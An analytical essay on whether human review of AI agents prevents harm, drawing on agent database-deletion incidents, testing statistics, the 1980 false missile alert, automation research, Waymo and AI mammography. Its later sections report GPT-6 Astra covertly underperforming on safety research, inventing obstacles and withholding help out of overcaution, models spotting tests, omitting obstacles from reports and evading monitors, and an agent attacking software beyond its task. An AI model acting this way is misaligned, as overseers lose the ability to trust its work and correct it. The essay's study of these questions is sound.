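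It is less clear whether Amazon's retail business also introduced a sign-off requirement. The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note from Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure. According to the note, junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, cites internal documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. Amazon calls the reports of new approval requirements false and confirms only that it updated its internal guidance.

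Replit and Railway mostly changed their software instead. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring earlier versions, and announced a mode in which the agent only plans. Railway now delays deletions made through its API by 48 hours, as it already did for those made on its website, and also delays deleting backups.

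| Change | Whether it relies on human attention |
|---|---|
| Separate development and live databases (Replit) | No, once someone has set up the separation correctly |
| Planning-only mode (Replit) | Yes, the user has to notice a mistake in the plan |
| 48-hour delay on deletions (Railway) | Yes, but only to notice that data is missing |
| Peer review for production access (AWS) | Yes, the peer has to recognise access that is too broad |

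Railway's delay requires the least judgement from a person. Crane could see that the database was gone without understanding the agent's command, and he knew within ten minutes. With the delay in place, he could have cancelled the deletion that afternoon. The delay would not have helped Meta, where the error exposed data instead of deleting it.

These changes show what each company thought would help or would reassure its customers, but not whether they worked. AWS says it introduced "numerous safeguards" after the Kiro disruption, so even if similar failures became rarer, outsiders could not tell how much peer review had contributed.

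### What incidents can and cannot establish

A single incident can disprove a general claim. The Replit deletion showed that a clear instruction is not always enough to stop an agent, and the PocketOS incident showed that whether a backup protects data depends on where it is stored. Incidents also show how an error got through, so other companies can check their own systems for the same gap, such as a powerful token in a forgotten file.

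Incident reports can't show how often agents' errors get through, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. Suppose news reports describe 10 deletions by agents that needed approval and 40 by agents that ran without it. If the agents without approval completed four times as many runs, the two groups had the same rate of deletions. If they completed twenty times as many, their rate was a fifth of the other group's.

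Reports also leave out most of the errors that reviewers catch. A developer who refuses to let an agent delete a database has no outage to explain and usually no reason to write about it. Even if reviewers stop most errors, a collection of incidents will therefore consist almost entirely of cases in which review was absent or failed, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch.

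Publicity distorts the sample further. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, and the incident with Yue's inbox made headlines partly because she works in AI safety. The same errors in a student's project would probably have gone unreported. News of a loss may also spread more widely than news of a recovery, which would make the typical incident look worse than it was.

PocketOS and Replit recovered their data, but data lost to an agent's error is not always fully recovered. In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and backups saved only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a television producer's live server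 that reportedly wiped the finished edit of a whole season. These four incidents are too few to show whether lost data is usually recovered.

Amazon's defence of Kiro also raises the question of whether autonomy made any difference. A tired engineer with PocketOS's token could have sent the same request to Railway, but would have been less likely to search unrelated files for a password to delete something nobody had mentioned. An experiment that assigned levels of review at random would therefore also need a group of people doing the same work by hand with the same access.

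Hosting companies could supply some of the missing figures. Now that Railway delays deletions, it could count how many its customers request through the API and how many they cancel within 48 hours, separating agents from people where it can tell them apart. Cancellations would be an imperfect measure of mistakes, because some customers would cancel after changing their minds and others would notice a mistake too late. But the count would include the thousands of deletions that went as intended, which news reports omit.

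## Rare, irreversible and concealed errors

Even a complete count of cancelled deletions would cover only errors that have already happened. An error can be so rare that a company has never seen it, yet so harmful that it outweighs all the others.

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, and a unit of harm is worth one minute of someone's time.

| Error | Chance per action | Expected number | Harm per error | Expected harm |
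|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 units | 10,000 units |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a million | 1 | 1,000,000 units | 1,000,000 units |

The catastrophic error accounts for 99% of the expected harm but only one in 1,001 expected errors. The agent's average error rate is 0.1001% with it and 0.1% without it, so nobody could tell the two cases apart from the average. If a better model halved the ordinary errors, the average would roughly halve, but expected harm would fall by only about 0.5%.

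The company's own records may be just as misleading. There is a 37% chance that a million actions include no catastrophic error. The company would then record about 10,000 units of harm and might conclude that its agent is a hundred times safer than it is.

Whether the rare error does more harm than ordinary errors depends on its rate. At one in a billion, it would add only 1,000 units, a tenth of the harm from ordinary errors. Even then, expected harm may understate the problem. A company can pay for a thousand ten-minute repairs out of its normal budget, but a single loss larger than everything it owns would bankrupt it. The company may therefore be right to spend more than the expected harm to avoid such a loss, as people do when they buy insurance.

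### What a clean test record can rule out

The obvious way to find an agent's failure rate is to test it. If each action fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* actions with no failures, setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate of about 3/*n*.

| Actions without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that a test this long reveals a one-in-a-million flaw |
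|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 63% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 95% |

After 10,000 clean actions, the failure rate could still be 300 times that of the catastrophic error in the example. An agent that makes that error once in a million actions would pass this test 99% of the time, so passing is almost no evidence that the flaw is absent. Ruling it out takes about 3 million clean actions, or about 4.7 million actions if one failure occurs along the way.

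At ten seconds per action, a thousand copies of an agent can complete 3 million actions in a little over eight hours. Making those actions independent tests is harder, because 3 million actions in 50 test environments mostly repeat the same situations. The deletion at PocketOS required a mismatched credential, a powerful token in an unrelated file, and backups stored in the same volume as the live data. A tester who had not thought to combine these conditions would not have found the error by running the same tests for longer. The count also has to restart when the agent gets a new model or wider permissions.

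Testers need far fewer trials if they know which situation is dangerous. Suppose an agent comes across a misplaced token once in 10,000 actions and misuses it one time in 100, so it fails about once in a million actions. If testers plant the token in every trial, about 300 trials without misuse are enough to rule out a misuse rate above 1%. But this method works only for dangers that someone has thought of.

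The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This limits human oversight, because the people who decide whether to release a model rely on those tests. The problem seems to be growing, as OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of such awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. If a model can recognise tests, even 3 million clean actions would limit only its failure rate in situations it identifies as tests.

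### How people recognised the false alarm of 1980

Since tests cannot rule out a rare catastrophe, people may want someone in place to recognise one. Mitchell and colleagues support this with the false warning of a Soviet missile attack in 1980, which they say only "human cross-verification between different warning systems" revealed. (The news story in their footnote is about a different scare, in November 1979, when simulated attack data got into a warning computer.)

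The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, describes a false alarm on 3 June. A display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles heading for the United States, and the number quickly jumped to 200. In less than two minutes, the command ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The same display showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first false reading. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's command centre began seeing 200 missiles.

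Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, traced the error to a faulty chip for the Senate's Armed Services Committee. NORAD, the American-Canadian command that analysed the warning data, constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random.

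According to Air Force staff whom the senators' team interviewed, every command post concluded within minutes that the warning was false, for three reasons:

- No satellite or radar had detected a missile.
- The numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts were receiving different numbers.

The first reason was the system's design. The satellites and a radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four main command posts, including NORAD, so officers could compare NORAD's processed warning with readings that had not passed through the faulty chip. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, confirms that no sensor system detected anything. The memo to Carter goes further than the senators and says officers were aware "from the beginning" that the alarm was probably false because no sensor readings supported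 it.

Human judgement mattered too, mainly because people noticed that the numbers made no sense. But a simple program could have compared the warning with the direct sensor readings, and the people on duty did not always wait for that comparison. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any sign of an attack, and did so. According to a fact sheet passed on by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, an airborne command post near Washington had already taxied into position for takeoff when the watch officer told it to hold.

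Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warnings returned. The crews started their engines again. Hart and Goldwater report that Strategic Air Command then changed the instruction so that, under most conditions, the duty officer would first compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data. A person had been in the loop both times, and part of the remedy was to give that person a better rule.

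The officers also had enough time. According to *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), another memo to Carter from the defence secretary, they recognised the error in two to three minutes, while a land-based missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. The formal conference about the threat did not end until 32 minutes after the first false reading. The officers needed only a few minutes because they already had the second set of readings in front of them. If every display had relied on the faulty chip, half an hour might not have been enough.

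So independent sensors provided the decisive evidence, and people had a few minutes to compare it with the warning. The system also limited the effect of a false reading, because the computers could display an attack but only people could order a response. A developer who sees an agent's command and the agent's own explanation of it is in a much worse position. To check them, the developer would need a separate source, such as the hosting company's record of which server is live. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, which left no time to consult such a record.

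Officials disagreed about how well the system had worked. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the country had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war, and that the "human part" of the system had correctly evaluated the error. Congress's audit office, the GAO, said in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both assessments can be right, because starting bomber engines in response to a false alarm is premature but still many steps from an attack.

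The record was too short to justify Brown's confidence that human safeguards would "catch all false-alerts". Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, counted seven false alarms since 1960, and NORAD's commander had expressed no confidence in any of them. By the calculation used for agents, a failure rate of up to 35% is still plausible after seven correct judgements. The record also doesn't show whether the commander would have recognised a real attack, because someone who dismissed every alarm would have had the same record. The Department of Defense memo includes a related concern, that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

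### Errors that an agent conceals

The faulty chip produced numbers that looked wrong, but an agent can leave out something it could have done and still produce work that looks like an honest attempt.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had covertly done worse work on safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended. OpenAI's findings, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, began with complaints from its researchers. The model was adding unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. The company's automated monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of these sessions.

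OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. One task in each pair looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

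A reviewer could hardly have noticed this in a single run, because Astra left most of the items undone in both versions. If the graded items were independent, OpenAI would have needed about 490 in each version for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. That is far fewer than the millions of actions needed to rule out a rare catastrophe. A concealed error is therefore much easier to find if it is common and testers have something to compare it with.

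People discovered the problem by comparing Astra's results with another model's, not by approving actions. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model. The second model provided an independent result, as the direct sensor readings did in 1980.

The cause is uncertain. Removing explicit refusals from the comparison narrowed the gap only from 6 percentage points to 5, according to IT之家. Also removing runs in which the model decided in its written reasoning to withhold help reduced it to 4.7. After OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt, the gap was 0.75 points. The simplest explanation is that the model was too cautious about research involving risky material, such as tests of whether a model can evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research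 but could not rule out motives that the model had not written down.

The motive matters for review even if the immediate harm is the same. An overcautious agent does less work whether or not anyone is looking, but a strategic one might choose moments when nobody could catch it. The catch rate on planted errors would then greatly overstate how often reviewers catch the agent's own errors. OpenAI also found that instructing Astra to be careful increased the gap by 50%, so ordinary safety instructions can make a hidden problem worse.

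In employees' everyday use, Astra's written reasoning included a decision to withhold help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of requests for capabilities research. These rates probably understate how often it withheld help, since most of the gap in the coding test came from runs without such a written decision. OpenAI's documentation, quoted by thezvi, describes the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol as more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they report on their work. A reviewer who checks finished work by reading the agent's summary would miss those obstacles.

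### Why models are becoming harder to monitor

A model's monitorability is how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended, according to the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In May 2026, AISI predicted that monitorability would decline, in a report that drew on interviews with 25 experts and was introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December, AISI had test results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

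Monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which monitors often read. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Monitors that see only actions have also become less reliable at catching models instructed to evade them. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

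These tests measure what models can conceal when researchers ask them to, not how often they conceal things in ordinary use. OpenAI makes this point in its safety overview for Astra, and adds that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious warnings of misbehaviour, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

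A drop in warnings is hard to interpret when monitorability is also falling. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and monitors flag 80 cases. If monitors flag 40 cases from a newer model, it may have misbehaved 50 times with monitors still catching 80%, or 100 times with monitors catching only 40%. To tell which happened, OpenAI would need to know how many cases the monitors missed.

An average improvement can also hide worse behaviour in one dangerous situation. In a separate AISI test reported by Financial Express, Astra completed a simulated attack on software outside its authorised task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. The rate fell substantially when the instructions made clear that anything not listed was off limits. No real system was at risk, and the work was unusual. But a company using Astra for such work would care more about the 29.2% than about the average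 over 54,000 coding tasks.

METR reached a reassuring conclusion in October 2026, when it judged the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models to be low. Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. That is a good reason to be less worried about those models, but it becomes weaker with each more capable one. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express the problem as a gap between two quantities:

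*G*(*t*) = *C*ₐᵢ(*t*) − *C*꜀ₒₙₜᵣₒₗ(*t*),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do at time *t* and the second for people's ability to evaluate, monitor and stop them. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula cannot produce a forecast. A widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate either, because there may be a margin to spare. METR's judgement suggests that such a margin existed in October and that it came mostly from the first term. If capabilities keep rising, the second term has to rise as well to preserve it.

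### Keeping reviewers or limiting agents

Some people conclude from rare and concealed errors that human review must stay wherever harm cannot be undone. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should remain able to say "no", particularly in high-stakes decisions, because even well-engineered systems can make catastrophic errors from trivial causes.

In the example of a million actions, reviewing only the irreversible ones can be worth the cost. If 0.8% are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of agents' actions, a person has 8,000 to review, which costs 80,000 units at ten minutes each. If the catastrophic error can happen only in one of those actions, review is worthwhile as long as the reviewer catches more than 8% of such errors. Even the testers who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands would exceed that threshold. Reviewing all million actions with the same care would cost ten times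 as much as the catastrophe.

This position assumes that someone can recognise irreversible actions beforehand, and that the reviewer has enough time and independent information to catch at least a few catastrophic errors. It also assumes that the company will not give the agent wider permissions because it has a reviewer. If trust in the reviewer doubled the chance of catastrophe, a reviewer who caught fewer than half of the catastrophic errors would leave the company worse off than having no reviewer.

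Reviewers are weakest against rare and hidden errors, so safety has to come from limiting what agents can do. If narrower permissions reduce the worst possible loss from a million units to 10,000, the expected harm from a catastrophic error falls by 99%, even if nobody notices the error. A reviewer would have to catch 99% of catastrophic errors to achieve the same reduction.

Defenders of this position must assume that developers can identify the worst outcomes in advance, even if they cannot predict the errors that lead to them. The limits must also still constrain agents as they become more capable, which is harder to verify as monitorability declines. The agent must also remain useful within the limits. An agent that answers customers must send messages, so a company cannot remove every irreversible action and still have the agent do its job. For the few irreversible actions that remain,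 a reviewer may be the best check available, so the two positions are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest.

Bengio and colleagues do not choose between them, since their report makes no specific policy recommendations. But they describe an "evidence dilemma" that affects both. AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so early action may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting may leave society exposed. A law that required approval of every action could entrench a weak check, but waiting for reliable data on one-in-a-million errors could mean acting only after one has caused a catastrophe.

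Neither position would have prevented Astra's underperformance. The model could do poor research without taking any irreversible actions, so a reviewer of those actions would have had nothing to examine. It also did not need wide permissions to leave work undone. The harm would come later, if people relied on the research and wrongly believed that a method had failed or that a model was safe. For important research, a company could give the same task to two unrelated models and compare the results. That would roughly double the cost of the agents, and it would not help if training had given both models the same doubts.

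## Whether the trade-off holds for automation in general

Researchers who studied earlier kinds of automation arrived at a general version of the trade-off. The more of a task a machine takes over, the better the work goes while the machine functions properly, and the worse people cope when it fails. This is known as the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a surgeon with a navigation system. The more the system does, the faster and more accurately the surgeon should work, but the worse the surgeon should do if the system makes an error.

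The idea goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including stepping in when the automation fails. The operator no longer practises the work and has the tiring job of watching a machine that seldom needs intervention. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems need more training than before, even though they have less to do. Mitchell and colleagues build on her paper in their argument about people who oversee AI agents.

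### What 18 experiments found

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey. They pooled 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree means that the machine does more within one stage of the work or takes over a later stage. There are four stages:

1. Gathering information, such as collecting the error messages about the login fault.
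2. Analysing it, such as naming the time-zone mistake as the cause.
3. Choosing an action, such as deciding which function to edit.
4. Carrying the action out, such as editing the function and restarting the service.

Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the degrees of automation within each experiment by how well people performed. They counted two degrees as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if performance always rises with automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent direction.

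| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

All four averages point in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, though the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Results varied a lot between experiments. Performance after a breakdown got worse with more automation in five of the nine experiments that measured it, and changed little or improved in the other four.

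The sharpest loss appeared when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared automation on either side of this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a general rule.

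If the boundary is real, almost every AI agent is on the riskier side of it, because agents choose and carry out actions. A developer could stay on the other side by having the agent find the cause of the login fault, then choosing the repair themselves. The meta-analysis found no degree of automation below which more automation brought benefits without costs, so it does not support the simpler advice that a medium degree is best.

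The meta-analysis provides less evidence about the second premise than it first seems to. Tau measures how consistently a trend runs in one direction, so a breakdown that takes people 5% longer to handle can get the same rank as one that takes them five times longer. The figures therefore can't show whether the drawbacks of automation grow faster than its benefits, and Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the trade-off is linear.

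The table also uses "failure" narrowly, to mean that the automation stopped working altogether and people had to do the task by hand. An AI agent more often keeps working but does the wrong thing, such as setting login sessions to last a day. The results for situation awareness are closer to this case, because some of those experiments counted how often people followed incorrect advice from the automation.

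### The challenge from nuclear control rooms

In all but four of the experiments, the participants were students. The strongest challenge to the trade-off comes from a study of people who do such work for a living. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant. A computer system helped the crews test pressure relief valves at four degrees of automation, from fully manual upwards. In some tests, a valve failed to close.

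Jamieson and Skraaning found that crews' situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They also did not find the expected drop in how well crews handled failures, or the expected effect on workload. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted the general claim for some time. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, described four studies that had disillusioned them and listed simulator experiments on automation going back to 1997. In an earlier reply to a critic, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers cannot work out from laboratory data how people will perform in complex ones. If they are right, more experiments with students would not predict what happens in a control room.

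Wickens and colleagues, who include three of the four people behind the meta-analysis, raised five objections to the nuclear study:

- The valve failed, but the computer system that helped the crews kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself.
- The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
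- The crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
- There were only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not test whether one kind of performance improved at the expense of the other.

The objection about the valve is the most damaging. Suppose the company's login service crashes while its coding agent works perfectly. The agent will probably help the developer find the fault, and a more capable and autonomous agent may help more. That is a real benefit of automation, but it does not show how the developer would cope if the agent had caused the crash.

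The objection about the small number of crews is also serious. If more automation made crews worse at handling failures by half a standard deviation, a simple comparison of eight crews under two conditions would detect the change only about a quarter of the time, so the lack of a significant effect is poor evidence that there was none. The rise in awareness is harder to dismiss on these grounds because the study did detect it, but that finding depends on the disputed measure.

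Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings, and regard the question as open. Other realistic tests are mixed or incomplete. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe studied expert operators in a complex simulation with three realistic levels of automation, and reports that the results confirmed some of the laboratory findings. In a later experiment on nuclear emergency procedures, people performed better and with less mental effort with computer guidance than with paper instructions, but they were less aware of the situation. Neither this experiment nor the original nuclear study tested what happens when the guidance is wrong.

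Better displays might reduce the problem. According to training slides hosted by NASA, the lumberjack effect is a general principle, and transparency, which helps people follow what the automation is doing, can weaken it. That is plausible, but the meta-analysis found no sign that the type of display mattered, perhaps because it included too few experiments to detect a difference. Tests of clearer displays for AI agents have had mixed results.

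### Why the failure rate matters too

Even if the lumberjack effect holds everywhere, more automation can be the better choice, because the effect describes only how bad things get when the automation fails. Expected harm also depends on how often it fails.

Suppose a company can automate a job lightly or heavily. Light automation saves 2 minutes each time it works and loses 30 minutes each time it fails. Heavy automation saves 6 minutes each time it works but loses 5 hours each time it fails, because the staff have forgotten how to do the job by hand. For the table, suppose also that both fail equally often.

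| Share of jobs in which the automation fails | Average saving with light automation | Average saving with heavy automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 minutes | 5.7 minutes |
| 1% | 1.7 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 2% | 1.4 minutes | −0.1 minutes |
| 5% | 0.4 minutes | −9.3 minutes |

The lumberjack effect is equally strong in every row, since a failure always costs ten times as much with heavy automation. Heavy automation is still the better choice as long as fewer than about 1.5% of jobs fail. Researchers can measure the cost of a failure by making the automation fail on purpose in an experiment, but the company has to get the failure rate from ordinary use.

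Heavy automation may also fail less often than light automation, because it does not depend on a distracted person for part of the job. In the example, if light automation fails in 2% of jobs and heavy automation in 0.5%, heavy automation saves about 4.5 minutes per job and light automation about 1.4. Anyone who uses the lumberjack effect to argue against autonomous agents therefore has to show that the agents fail often enough, or that their worst failures are severe enough, to outweigh the gains.

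### Driverless and supervised cars

Driving is a useful comparison because public roads have automated cars both with and without a person supervising from the driving seat. In some cars, a person must watch the automation and take over if it fails. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis with no one in the driving seat.

Waymo reports that its cars drove more than 270 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas up to June 2026. It estimates that they were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

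Waymo has an obvious interest in these figures, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on only 64 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere between about 60% and 76%.

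Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers*. In Austin it was 4% higher, though IIHS had too little data there to draw a conclusion.

Researchers also had to decide which crashes to compare. Automated-vehicle companies had to report even trivial scrapes to the government, while human drivers don't report about half of their crashes to the police. IIHS reviewed 736 incidents involving several companies and judged that human drivers would have reported only 22% of them, so its results depend partly on those judgements.

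The evidence on cars that a person must supervise is mostly about attention. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviewed studies of cruise control that keeps its distance from the car in front, and of cars that do nearly all the driving. With both, drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware of the situation than people driving manually. Highly automated cars made this much easier to do, because the driver no longer had to keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the research on partly automated cars as mixed, both on where drivers look and on mental workload, though some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on.

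The evidence does not show that a car is safer with no supervisor than with a bored one. Waymo's figures are crash rates, while the studies of supervised driving measured workload and where people looked. The cars, software and roads also differ. TechSpot notes that Waymo's cars drove in mapped areas, mostly on low-speed streets, and that the IIHS study included no highways. People use driver assistance on many other roads, including highways.

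Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) point out that the human average Waymo is compared with includes old cars and distracted drivers. Waymo's advantage may therefore come partly from modern sensors and automatic emergency braking, which human-driven cars can also have. A sober, attentive person in a new car would be a tougher standard. The engineer Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University adds that totals can obscure unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents.

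The ideal test would run the same cars with the same software on the same roads, with a supervisor in half of them. Waymo's records come closer to this than anything else in the IIHS data. Of its 89 police-reportable crashes, 64 happened in driverless cars and 25 in cars with a person at the wheel. Dividing those 25 by the number of supervised miles would give a crash rate to compare with the driverless one. The comparison could still mislead, because a company has most reason to use supervisors where it trusts its software least.

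The Waymo results still weaken one general version of the argument, that each step away from human control makes a system more dangerous. A supervised car needs a person who is ready to take over, and the automation makes that person less ready. A driverless car has no such person, so its designers have to make it handle its own failures. The most dangerous level of automation could therefore be in the middle, where a person has to take over when the system fails but has little else to do.

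Waymo's record is still too short to establish how often its cars have fatal crashes. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have only about three over the 270 million miles in Waymo's record. Injuries are more common, so a large change in their rate can be detected much sooner than a change in the rate of deaths.

### One radiologist instead of two

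Researchers tested removing a human check from breast screening in a randomised trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The trial compared this with a system in which AI did much of the second reader's work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for nearly 106,000 women, randomly assigned to one system or the other.

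The AI scored each examination for cancer risk from 1 to 10 and helped the radiologist spot suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations had a single reader. For every 100 women, the radiologists therefore did about 110 readings instead of 200, a reduction of 45%, which is close to the 44% that the trial measured.

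| Result | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and the other figures from Gommers and colleagues. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They matter most here because they include cancers the radiologists and the AI missed.

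AusDoc's headline, that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, is too strong, because the plausible range runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and they did. The share of cancers found did rise by more than chance would easily explain.

Finding more cancers does not always help, since some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Many may be early finds that make treatment easier. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues this on the grounds that most were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.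 Longer follow-up would show how many of the women benefited.

The evidence was less clear at an earlier stage. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the detection rates after the first 80,033 women were 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The rate of false positives was 1.5% in both groups. A hospital that stopped counting then would have known that detection had not fallen, but could not have been confident that it had risen.

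Other studies also found more cancers with AI. In Germany, a study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. With AI, detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, while radiologists' workload fell by a third. In another Swedish study, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and called back 4% fewer women, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The paper warns that the gains depend on the AI tool and on how a clinic uses it.

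The second radiologist must have caught some abnormalities that the first missed, or there would have been little reason to employ a second. The trial suggests that the AI made up for losing those catches, at least in total. However, the trial could not separate the effect of sorting the examinations from the effect of marking suspicious areas, so a clinic that copied only the sorting might get worse results.

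At least one person still read every woman's images. The trial therefore supports replacing most second readings, but it does not show what would happen without the first. It also compared AI-supported screening with a strong existing system, so a company with no review cannot expect similar results from adding an AI model and one tired employee.

### Conditions that separate the cases

Both fields reduced or removed a human check, and the measured results were as good as before or better. The laboratory experiments found problems when people lost track of a task and then had to take control of it again. Five conditions may explain much of the difference, and AI agents meet some of them better than others.

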